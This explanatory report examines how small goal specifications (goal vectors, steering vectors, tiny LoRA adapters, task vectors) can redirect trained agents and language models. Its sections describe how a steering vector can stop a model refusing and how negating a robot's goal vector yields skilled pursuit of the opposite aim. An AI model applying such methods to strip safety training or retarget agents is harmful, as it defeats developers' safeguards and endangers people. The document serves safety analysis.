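# Safety risks of general agents that a small goal specification can retarget

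## What does it mean to retarget an agent with a small specification?

Retargeting an AI agent means changing what a trained agent pursues while leaving most of its abilities in place. Building a capable agent from scratch is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Redirecting an existing agent can take only a sentence of instructions, a list of a few hundred numbers, or a small file of extra weights. This is a safety concern because someone who could never afford to build such an agent may still be able to turn one to a new purpose, including a purpose its developer tried to rule out.

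### Models, agents and goals

Most current AI systems run on a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a learned number that sets the connection's strength. A large language model has billions of weights. When someone gives the network a text or an image, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. The network uses the same weights for every input, but its activations exist only while it processes a particular one.

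Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The resulting pretrained model has broad knowledge and many latent skills but is not yet a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning trains this model further, usually on far less data, to suit it to a task or a style of response. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably.

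A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Developers usually build an agent by wrapping a pretrained model in software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In a robot, for instance, the policy turns joint readings into motor commands.

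An agent like this can have general skills and no fixed job, so it needs a goal specification, which sets what it pursues. The specification may be an instruction, a vector (a list of numbers) or a change to the weights.

### Where a small specification can enter

The most familiar place for a goal specification is the agent's input. As Bengio and colleagues note, users often give agents goals in ordinary language, and a different sentence produces a different task. The input can also be numerical. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) trained a humanoid robot policy that takes a vector of 256 numbers alongside the robot's sensor readings. Changing the vector can make the robot walk sideways, sit on the ground or raise its arms, without any change to the policy's weights. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) had earlier used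 the same principle to control a simulated humanoid, which performed competitively with methods designed for single tasks.

Both are goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes the goal as an input along with the observation. They are also behavioural foundation models, which are trained without a task and can immediately act on a new reward function (the rule that scores how well an agent is doing).

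A specification can also enter partway through the computation, through the model's activations. The activations at one layer of a language model are a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of behaviour. A steering vector is one of these directions, and an operator can add it to the activations or subtract it from them while the model runs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are steering vectors for personality traits. Software can extract a persona vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it suppresses the trait, with no retraining.

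The last place is the weights themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, so the specification isn't small. An adapter is smaller because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The most common kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + AB, where A is a tall thin matrix and B a short wide one. The rank is the number of independent directions in which AB can change W. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so the adapter has 8,192 numbers to learn for this matrix, about one for every 2,000 in the original. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

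Adapters can be far smaller than that. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91% with an adapter of 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes.

| Entry point | Example | Size of the specification | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Goal vector for the humanoid of Li and colleagues | 256 numbers | 31.9 million weights in the policy |
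| Activations | Steering vector in a mid-sized language model | A few thousand numbers | Several billion weights |
| Weights | Smallest ordinary LoRA adapter on the language model Llama 3 8B | About 3 million numbers | 8 billion weights |
| Weights | Adapter of Morris and colleagues | 13 numbers | 7.6 billion weights |

These entry points differ in who can use them and how long their effects last. Anyone with access to a chat window can change the input. Steering requires control over the running network, and training an adapter requires either the weights or a developer's permission to train on top of them. Anyone can use all three methods on an open-weight model, one whose weights are available for anyone to download, run and modify. An instruction or a steering vector works only while someone supplies it. Once someone has merged an adapter into the weights, every copy of the modified model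 includes the change.

### Why a short specification can be enough

Twenty-six bytes can hold about five English words, too few to explain how to solve a maths problem. If a specification that short makes a model perform skilfully, nearly all of the skill must already be in the model. The specification selects among behaviours the model has. Similarly, a library shelfmark can identify one book among millions with a dozen characters that contain none of its text.

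Each bit in a specification doubles the number of options it can distinguish, so k bits can pick out one of 2^k. Twenty bits can pick out one option from about a million. Twenty-six bytes, or 208 bits, can pick out one from roughly 4 × 10^62, which is more than the number of atoms in the Sun. But 208 bits is very little training data. The largest training set in the experiments described below, made up of maths problems, came to about 30 million bits, some 144,000 times as much.

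2^k is an upper bound on the number of distinct useful behaviours, because many of the possible settings will do the same thing as each other or nothing useful. Somebody also has to find a good setting, usually by training on many examples, so a short specification may have taken a lot of work to find.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea of selection into a measurement. The hypothesis in their title holds that language models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training merely brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then ask how long the program must be if it may use a model's weights for free:

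C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) such that program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's weights. The amount of information the model contains about the task is the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. No procedure can compute the exact minimum program length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they could find, and the real minimums may be lower.

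The size of a program here includes everything a user would have to add to the model: a few lines of code, plus a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. Prompts and examples are counted in compressed form. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths word problems, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with nothing added. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly contained a prompt, the mid-length ones a handful of training examples, and the longest an adapter.

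In the most telling comparison, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same methods on a copy of the smaller Olmo3-7B with random weights. Their best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained weights. The same kinds of additions achieved almost nothing in a network that had no learned abilities to select.

The same experiments show the limits of selection. Reaching a pretrained model's best score often took programs megabytes long. For the smallest model, SmolLM3, scores on the maths problems levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. But after fine-tuning and the other training that follows pretraining, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that part of this drop in length may be an artefact, because the later training had included practice data for the same tasks.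 If the pattern holds more widely, a short specification can achieve the most in the models that people actually deploy.

None of these tasks was harmful, and getting a model to do arithmetic is quite different from giving it a new objective. But the researchers suggest applying their measure to unsafe tasks, to estimate how much easier releasing a model's weights would make those tasks.

### Ability and goal as separate things

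Philosophers had a version of this idea before large language models existed. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and these skills can be used to pursue any goal.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not imply that giving an agent a chosen goal is easy in practice. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a particular trained agent, whose abilities and tendencies already depend on the same weights, can easily be given a new goal.

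### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who report that a small change "retargeted" a model may mean any of the following:

- a small change altered the agent's behaviour;
- the altered agent stayed competent;
- the agent had a distinct goal, and the change replaced it.

Changed behaviour is the easiest to establish, since it only requires comparing outputs before and after. But it is weak evidence of anything more, because random damage to the weights also changes behaviour and would not count as redirecting the agent.

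Researchers need to test an altered agent's competence separately from its refusals, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests but now answers them wrongly is of limited use to an attacker. They have to measure both how well the agent does at its new objective and whether it has kept unrelated skills, such as writing code or following a long plan, since a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other.

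The claim about goals is the hardest to test, because it concerns what is inside the agent. The LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes one form a replaceable goal could take. A general-purpose search takes in a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. Route-finding software is a simple case, since the same procedure finds a different route when the destination changes. If a trained network contained such a search, the goal would enter at an identifiable place, and changing the goal would leave the planning intact.

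Li and colleagues built such a place into their humanoid. Nobody built one into a language model's weights, and training may not have produced one. The model may instead have many learned responses to different situations, with no single component that represents its goal. If a steering vector stops a model from refusing requests, it may have replaced the model's goal, or it may have removed one habit that interrupted the model's normal helpfulness and left its other tendencies unchanged. Bostrom makes the related point that for an agent to have a set of motivations at all, they may need to be integrated with the way it makes decisions. Tests of output alone can easily miss the difference between a replaced goal and a lost habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes goals and values in its definition of alignment but notes that the current emphasis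 tends to be on behaviour.

An attacker only needs to change an agent's behaviour while leaving its skills intact, whether or not the agent has an internal goal. But the proposal to align an AI by pointing its internal search at a good target can work only if the AI has such a goal to replace.

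## How can an agent take its objective as a vector?

Goal-conditioned agents are designed so that their goal can be replaced. They come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Early versions could accept little more than a place to reach, but later ones accept a compressed description of a whole reward function.

### From one goal to many

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent for a single reward function. The agent learns a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following its policy. The total weights a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent picks the action with the highest value. If the reward function changes, the old values are wrong and the agent has to train again.

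Schaul, Horgan, Gregor and Silver introduced universal value function approximators in 2015, which add the goal to the network's inputs. The network estimates Q(s, a, g), where g might be a position in a maze, and uses the same weights for every goal in the range. Learning about one goal can help the network with nearby goals, because the routes to two nearby places are mostly the same.

Such agents are hard to train when only the exact goal earns a reward. An agent wandering through a large maze almost never reaches the chosen spot, so nearly every attempt scores zero. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, lets the agent learn from these failures. If the agent was aiming for the north-east corner and ended up at the south door, the training procedure stores the attempt a second time with the south door as its goal, which makes it a success.

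Without this relabelling, an agent may fail to learn at all. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) trained agents to reach any of 148 positions in the video game Ms. Pacman. A standard goal-conditioned method learned nothing until they added hindsight relabelling.

But these agents accept only the kind of goal they were built for. Touati and Ollivier point out that an agent trained to reach single places cannot later take on "reach the nearer of these two places" or "reach this place but avoid that one".

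Successor features, from work by Barreto and colleagues in 2017, allow a wider range of objectives. They describe each state s by a short list of numbers, φ(s), called its features. A walking robot's features might include its forward speed and the height of its head. The successor features ψ are the discounted total of the features the agent can expect to meet:

ψ^π(s, a) = expected sum over t ≥ 0 of γ^t φ(s_{t+1}), after taking a in s and then following policy π

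If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s)·w, then the value is the same weighted sum of the successor features, Q(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This separates forecasting what will happen from scoring it, so an agent can compute values for new weights w without forecasting again. Borsa and colleagues extended the idea in 2018 by training a family of policies, one for each weight vector, so that an agent could also act on new weights.

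Performance then depends heavily on the features. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) gives the example of n positions arranged in a ring, where the agent can step left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough to give the best possible policy for reaching any point on the ring, so the agent doesn't need a separate feature for each position. Sensible-looking features can also fail completely. Plain x and y coordinates did not work as features in the paper's maze experiments, because no weighted sum of x and y peaks at a spot in the middle of a maze.

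### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's method learns the features as well. It starts from the successor measure, which records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each future state s′:

M^π(s, a, s′) = sum over t ≥ 0 of γ^t × Pr(s_{t+1} = s′ | s, a, π)

No reward appears in this formula. Once the successor measure is known, the value of an action under any reward function is the sum of M^π(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all future states. The difficulty is size, since M needs an entry for every combination of state, action and future state, and a separate set of entries for every policy. The method therefore approximates it as a product of two learned functions:

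M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The forward representation F and the backward representation B each output a vector of d numbers. F summarises where the agent goes if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. B summarises the ways of reaching a state s′. When F·B is large, s′ is easy to reach from s. The term ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data.

The goal vector and the policy then follow from two short formulas:

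z = average over the training states of r(s)B(s)

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z)·z

Substituting the approximation into the value formula gives the value of an action as F(s, a, z) times the sum of ρ(s′)r(s′)B(s′). That sum is z, so F(s, a, z)·z is the policy's own value function for the reward r. The policy always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, and any policy with that property is optimal. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact factorisation would give optimal policies for every reward function. With an approximate factorisation, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the error.

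Training uses no rewards. It repeatedly draws a random z and some recorded steps from the environment, then adjusts F and B until the forecast from one state agrees with what happened next plus the discounted forecast from there. It also shifts the policy for that z towards actions with a high F·z. After training, an operator can specify a reward as a formula or as a sample of scored states. To send the agent to a single state s, the operator can set z = B(s).

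### An example with three states

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a world with three states. The agent starts in state 0, where it can stay or move to state 1 or state 2, and it can never leave state 1 or state 2 once there. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) uses this layout, but the numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose the training data contain the three states equally often, and training has produced a two-dimensional B with B(0) = (1, 1), B(1) = (1, 0) and B(2) = (0, 1).

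For a reward of 3 in state 1 and nothing elsewhere, the goal vector is:

z = ⅓ × [0 × (1, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1)] = (1, 0)

The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Objective | Reward in states 0, 1, 2 | Goal vector z |
|---|---|---|
| Reach state 1 | 0, 3, 0 | (1, 0) |
| Reach state 2 and avoid state 1 | 0, −3, 3 | (−1, 1) |
| Avoid state 1 (the first reward negated) | 0, −3, 0 | (−1, 0) |
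| Stay in state 0 and avoid the others | 3, −3, −3 | (0, 0) |

Older goal-conditioned agents could not take on objectives like the second one after training. The vector for the second objective is B(2) minus B(1), where state 2 is the target and state 1 is the forbidden state. Touati and Ollivier used this kind of subtraction to steer agents around forbidden positions in mazes and in Ms. Pacman without retraining them.

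Negating the first reward only changes the sign of z, because z is an average of r(s)B(s) and every term changes sign. An accidental minus sign in the code would have the same effect as a deliberate one.

F and the policy both take z as an input, so negating the vector to (−1, 0) produces the forecasts and the policy that training developed for (−1, 0). If F is accurate, that policy goes to state 2 and stays out of state 1. This differs from reversing the old policy by choosing its lowest-rated action at every step, because each old rating is based on the agent taking that action once and then going back to seeking state 1. Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal F stays the same when someone multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds a constant. Their result does not cover negative multiples, which generally require different behaviour.

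An agent may therefore pursue the opposite of its intended objective quite skilfully. In Touati and Ollivier's version, z is drawn from a distribution centred on zero during training, so the agent practises −z as often as z. The potential harm depends on the original objective. An agent meant to reach state 1 would stay away from it if its objective were negated, while one meant to avoid state 1 would head straight for it.

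The last row shows a different problem. Staying put is the best action, but the goal vector is zero, so every action scores zero and the agent has no basis for choosing. Two numbers cannot represent every pattern of reward over three states. These features can't represent the first reward exactly either. Their closest match to 0, 3, 0 is 1, 2, −1, but state 1 still has the highest score, so the agent still goes to the right place.

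### How well do these agents perform?

The early tests used small simulated worlds. Touati and Ollivier's agents reached targets as well as a goal-conditioned baseline did, both with a virtual robot arm and in Ms. Pacman, provided the vectors were long enough. With only 25 numbers in a simple maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal because the short vector blurred the reward across neighbouring positions.

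Touati and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 13 tasks, including finding goals in a maze and making simulated bodies walk, run, jump and flip. Most of the goal vectors had 50 numbers. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate agent for each task on the same recorded data, with the task's rewards added. Forward-backward agents reached 81% of the performance of these single-task agents on average, and 85% on one of the three datasets. The next best method reached 74%. These worlds were deterministic and fairly simple, so the results are weak evidence about messier settings.

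A humanoid body is much harder to control. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that plain forward-backward training tends to settle on a few poor policies when the data or the vector is too limited. So they also trained their agent, Meta Motivo, on about 29 hours of recorded human movement, with a training term that rewarded policies for moving like the recordings. Across 45 reward functions, it achieved 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch for each one. Its average across rewards, target poses and imitation of movements was 73.4%. A larger version, with 288 million weights instead of 25 million, raised the score on rewards to 72%.

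Reward scores may understate how useful the agent was. Fifty people compared clips of Meta Motivo with clips of the agents trained for each task, and judged the two about equally successful on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases. Many of the reward functions didn't specify a style of movement, so the agent took its style from the recordings of people. Li and colleagues built their humanoid policy on the same algorithm and report that its space of goal vectors is smooth.

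Some of the remaining shortfall comes from the way operators compute z. They usually use least squares, which picks the vector whose reconstructed reward is closest to the real one on average across all states. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that this is the wrong target. High-reward states are often rare, so a vector can fit the many unimportant states well and get the few important ones wrong. They prove that the loss in performance is at most the product of two errors, one in the reconstructed reward and one in where the resulting policy spends its time. If the policy spends its time in the right states, a badly reconstructed reward does no harm, as with the first reward in the three-state example.

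The method starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, average success rose from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward features, and from 32.6% to 45.3% with another type of feature. The method also improved performance on 42 of Meta Motivo's 45 reward tasks. The adjustment took less than 1.5 seconds and left the agent's weights unchanged, so all of the improvement came from a better goal vector. Tests that use the standard formula can therefore underestimate what an agent can already do.

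*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related fault. Training errors can shift z towards behaviour that looks good only because the value estimates extend beyond the data. The correction is to search for a vector that scores well while keeping the agent in situations the data cover.

Other work in 2026 has made the training simpler. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) learns features by predicting the next state's features. On its own, this made the features of different states grow more alike, which shrank the range of rewards they could express. With a penalty that keeps features distinct, the method matched or beat more complicated ones. Zheng and colleagues removed a circularity in the original training, in which F and the policy depend on each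 other. Their version learns forecasts for one fixed policy and then makes a single round of improvements. It performed 24% better on average across ten sets of tasks.

### What a goal vector leaves out

A vector of d numbers can exactly describe only a d-dimensional family of rewards. The agent approximates any reward outside that family, and Touati and Ollivier note that it treats a reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of states and actions, which is infinitely many in a continuous world. With fewer dimensions, some reward functions produce arbitrarily large errors in the agent's value estimates, and a bigger network does not help.

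Longer vectors only partly solve the problem. In one of Tu and colleagues' maze tests, the success rate with least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, with the goal inferred from the same number of scored states. Their own method's success rate stayed near 80% or above at every vector length.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that developers usually do not train these agents to maximise performance on later tasks, since nobody knows the tasks in advance. They instead train the agents to make accurate forecasts, which is supposed to lead to good performance.

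The training data also limits what these agents can do. Jeen (2024) found in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that forward-backward agents overestimate the value of actions missing from their data, and more so when the dataset is smaller or less varied. Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground, which are very different from the motions in its recordings. It also senses only its own body, so it cannot handle objects or find its way around a room.

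Changes in the environment also hurt performance. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained forward-backward agents on mazes whose doors moved between episodes. The agents averaged their forecasts over all the layouts and learned policies that suited none of them. Agents with an added component that infers the current layout from recent experience earned up to twice the reward. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found a milder effect in a simulated humanoid. Training under varied wind and gravity increased its error in joint positions by about 13%, and a similar component cut the increase to about 4%.

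### A new objective without a training run

Giving one of these agents a new objective takes only a calculation. Meta Motivo needed about seven seconds to score a set of stored states under a new reward function and about three more to compute z. Fine-tuning and adapters both require a training run, which a developer can sometimes monitor or inspect. These agents have no second training stage, and the original one contains no objectives beyond random vectors. Inspecting it could reveal the agent's abilities but not the objectives someone will later give it.

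The policy also has no built-in way to distinguish harmful rewards from useful ones. It receives rewards only as numbers attached to states, already averaged into z. Forward-backward training includes nothing like a language model's safety training, so if the agent's features can express both goals, it will act on a vector for knocking someone over just as it would on one for standing up.

For now, that condition rules out many goals. An agent that senses only its own joints, for example, cannot represent "someone". *OMG* (2026), a paper on generating motion for humanoid robots, describes the skills of agents such as Meta Motivo as basic movements close to low-level control. The risk would grow as developers extend the features to cover camera input and objects.

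One advantage of an explicit goal is that an operator could check an unfamiliar vector by mapping F·z before letting an agent act on it. Touati and Ollivier drew such maps for a maze, and the targets and forbidden regions show up clearly. A map would be harder to read for a humanoid, whose state in Meta Motivo has 358 dimensions.

Several existing techniques could constrain what such an agent does, although most were designed for other purposes. The simplest is to subtract forbidden states from z, but whoever writes the next vector can leave this restriction out because it is part of the goal specification. Training Meta Motivo on human movement biases the style of its behaviour towards what is natural, but does not exclude harmful goals. Touati and Ollivier showed that B can be trained on only part of the state, such as the agent's position, to make learning easier. This would also prevent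 z from directly specifying rewards that depend on anything else, though a reward based on position could still serve as a proxy for some of them.

A more direct approach is to check the robot's actions. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a safety layer that works with any general-purpose robot model and keeps the robot within explicit limits, such as the edges of its workspace. These limits would hold whatever goal vector the robot received. But the designers have to know the limits in advance and write them as smooth mathematical functions, and the layer doesn't stop the robot from achieving a harmful objective within those limits. The layer also works only if the operator leaves it switched on.

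## Why can a small change to the weights redirect a large model?

A language model has no input for a goal vector like Meta Motivo's, so an operator who wants a lasting change has to alter its weights. Although a model has billions of weights, experiments since 2018 show that moving them in only a few directions can often produce a useful change. Many different settings of the weights solve the same problem, and pretraining seems to leave a model close to some of those settings.

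### Training in a few random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how many numbers training really needs to adjust. They gave a network D random starting weights, θ₀, and froze them. They also generated a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and froze that too. Training could then change only x, a list of d numbers:

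θ = θ₀ + Px

Each number in x moves the network along one random direction in the space of all its weights, so nearly every weight changes, but only in d independent ways. The researchers repeated the training with increasing values of d until the network reached 90% of a normally trained network's score. The smallest d that works is the problem's measured intrinsic dimension.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives a toy example of a list of 1,000 numbers in which the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 dimensions of solutions, so a search that can move only along combinations of ten random directions will almost certainly reach one. A search needs fewer directions when the set of solutions has more dimensions. In three-dimensional space, for example, a line in a random direction will almost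 certainly cross an infinite plane but miss a single point.

A network of 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of the number of weights. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights mostly added more ways of solving the same problem.

Those networks started from random weights, whereas Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) started from pretrained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adjusting 207 numbers, which take up less than a kilobyte, was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

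They also pretrained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Base, from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks during pretraining. It kept falling, although pretraining used no data from those tasks. Intrinsic dimension also tended to be lower for larger pretrained models, whereas size had made little difference for the digit networks. Both results fit the idea that a model that has already learned more needs less added to it. But the size comparison is rough, because it mixes models that different teams pretrained in different ways.

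The 90% threshold is also lenient. On a question with two possible answers, if full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, an adapter needs only 76.5%. The measurement also depends on the training method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that a set of random directions may contain a solution that training fails to find.

### What a low-rank adapter does

LoRA learns which directions to use instead of drawing them at random. At rank 1, the product AB that it adds to a weight matrix W is a single column a times a single row b. If x is the list of activations entering the layer, the output becomes:

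(W + AB)x = Wx + a(b·x)

The product b·x is one number, which measures how strongly the activations point in the direction b. The adapter multiplies a by this number and adds the result to the layer's output. In effect, it detects one feature of the input and shifts the output in one fixed direction, like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The later layers process the shifted activations with all their learned weights, so a small shift early on can lead to quite different behaviour.

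*LoRA* reports results as good as or better than those of full fine-tuning for four language models, including GPT-3. Training an adapter can also be cheap. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights, and they estimate that reproducing their best version costs $9. That version solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American maths competition, compared with 7 before training. Another team trained all the weights of the same starting model, and their version also solved 13. The test is small, however, and the *Tina* result comes from the best of several saved versions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapter mainly teaches the model the format of successful reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely unchanged.

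### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector τ is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. It has as many entries as the model has weights, so it isn't a small file. But it is a single direction, and a user can control how far to move along it with one number, λ:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and λ scales that change before it is added to the pretrained model. Setting λ to 1 recreates the fine-tuned model, a value between 0 and 1 applies part of the change, and a negative value moves the weights the opposite way. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) tested this on image classifiers and text models. Adding several task vectors to one pretrained model made it proficient in all the tasks, and it sometimes did better than models fine-tuned on a single task.

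Subtracting a task vector weakens a behaviour. For example, a developer could fine-tune a copy of a model on abusive text, compute the task vector and subtract it from the original model. Damaging the whole model would also reduce abuse, so researchers also test the edited model on an unrelated control task. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) requires the edited model to keep at least 95% of its original performance on that task.

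Task vectors can also form analogies. Suppose a developer wants a model to classify restaurant reviews but has labels only for product reviews. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the general formula, which in this case becomes:

τ(classify restaurant reviews) = τ(classify product reviews) + τ(predict restaurant text) − τ(predict product text)

The last two terms supply the change of subject, and the first supplies the skill of classifying.

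The arithmetic fails when the vectors interfere. Suppose a model has three weights, and task A changes them by (2, 0, 1) while task B changes them by (0, 3, −1). The sum is (2, 3, 0), so neither task gets the change it needed in the third weight. Addition works best when the vectors are nearly perpendicular, because they then have little overlap to cancel. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that networks respond to weight changes in a highly nonlinear way, so a combination can produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the separate vectors.

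It is therefore surprising that task arithmetic works. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly, in which case the effects would add up. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this by replacing the networks with linear approximations and applying the same task vectors. Accuracy after adding the vectors dropped significantly, so the real networks must also rely on their nonlinear parts. However, the linear versions did better when the vectors were subtracted.

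The paper's explanation is weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the model's output on its own task's inputs and leaves other inputs alone. A vector for recognising road signs would then have no effect on photographs of food. This separation is useful for changing one behaviour and keeping the rest, but it may not extend to goals. A new goal has to change what an agent does with inputs its existing skills already handle, so retargeting an agent can't rely on this kind of separation.

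### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has millions of numbers when it covers every matrix in a large model. Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA to find out how far that could shrink. It changes each weight matrix as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. TinyLoRA keeps only the top few directions, usually two. The matrices P₁ to P_u are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which control how the adapter recombines directions that W already amplifies strongly. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so one list of numbers, or in the extreme case a single number, can adjust the entire network.

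The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Morris and colleagues trained it on 7,500 grade-school maths word problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem four times and received a reward when its final answer exactly matched the correct one. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce written solutions word by word.

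Reinforcement learning raised the score from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with an adapter of the same size. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Training a single number with reinforcement learning added about four points. Supervised fine-tuning needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

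Morris and colleagues explain the gap by how much each method makes the adapter store. A written solution contains a method, along with particular phrasing, layout and choices of detail. Nothing in the text marks which of these matter, so supervised fine-tuning pushes the adapter to reproduce them all. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information from each attempt is whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit. Over three passes through the 7,500 problems, that comes to at most 90,000 bits. Features unrelated to correctness appear about equally often in right and wrong attempts, so their effects tend to cancel out.

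This is a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't test it separately from other effects. The model did not write the solutions used for supervised fine-tuning, so the adapter also had to shift the model towards someone else's writing style. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if the model trained on its own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer comparison.

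They also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer numbers to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. They suggest that models with trillions of weights may need only a handful of numbers for many tasks. If so, the specification needed to redirect a model would shrink as models become more capable. But they observed this trend in only one family of models and one subject. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well.

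### How much of the gain was new ability?

The starting score of 76% is lower than other measurements of the same model. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the model on harder competition problems and compared it with another team's score of 88.2% for the untrained model on the grade-school test. That higher starting score left much less room for improvement.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, retested the model with their own version of TinyLoRA. They found that the model scored about 91% with no training.

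| Experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training problems | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, first | Grade-school | 76% | 91% (13 numbers) |
| Morris and colleagues, second | Competition | 88.2% | 91.8% (13 numbers) |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Competition | 90.9% | 91.0% (16 numbers) |

*Scores on the grade-school test. The last row is an average over four sampled answers to each problem.*

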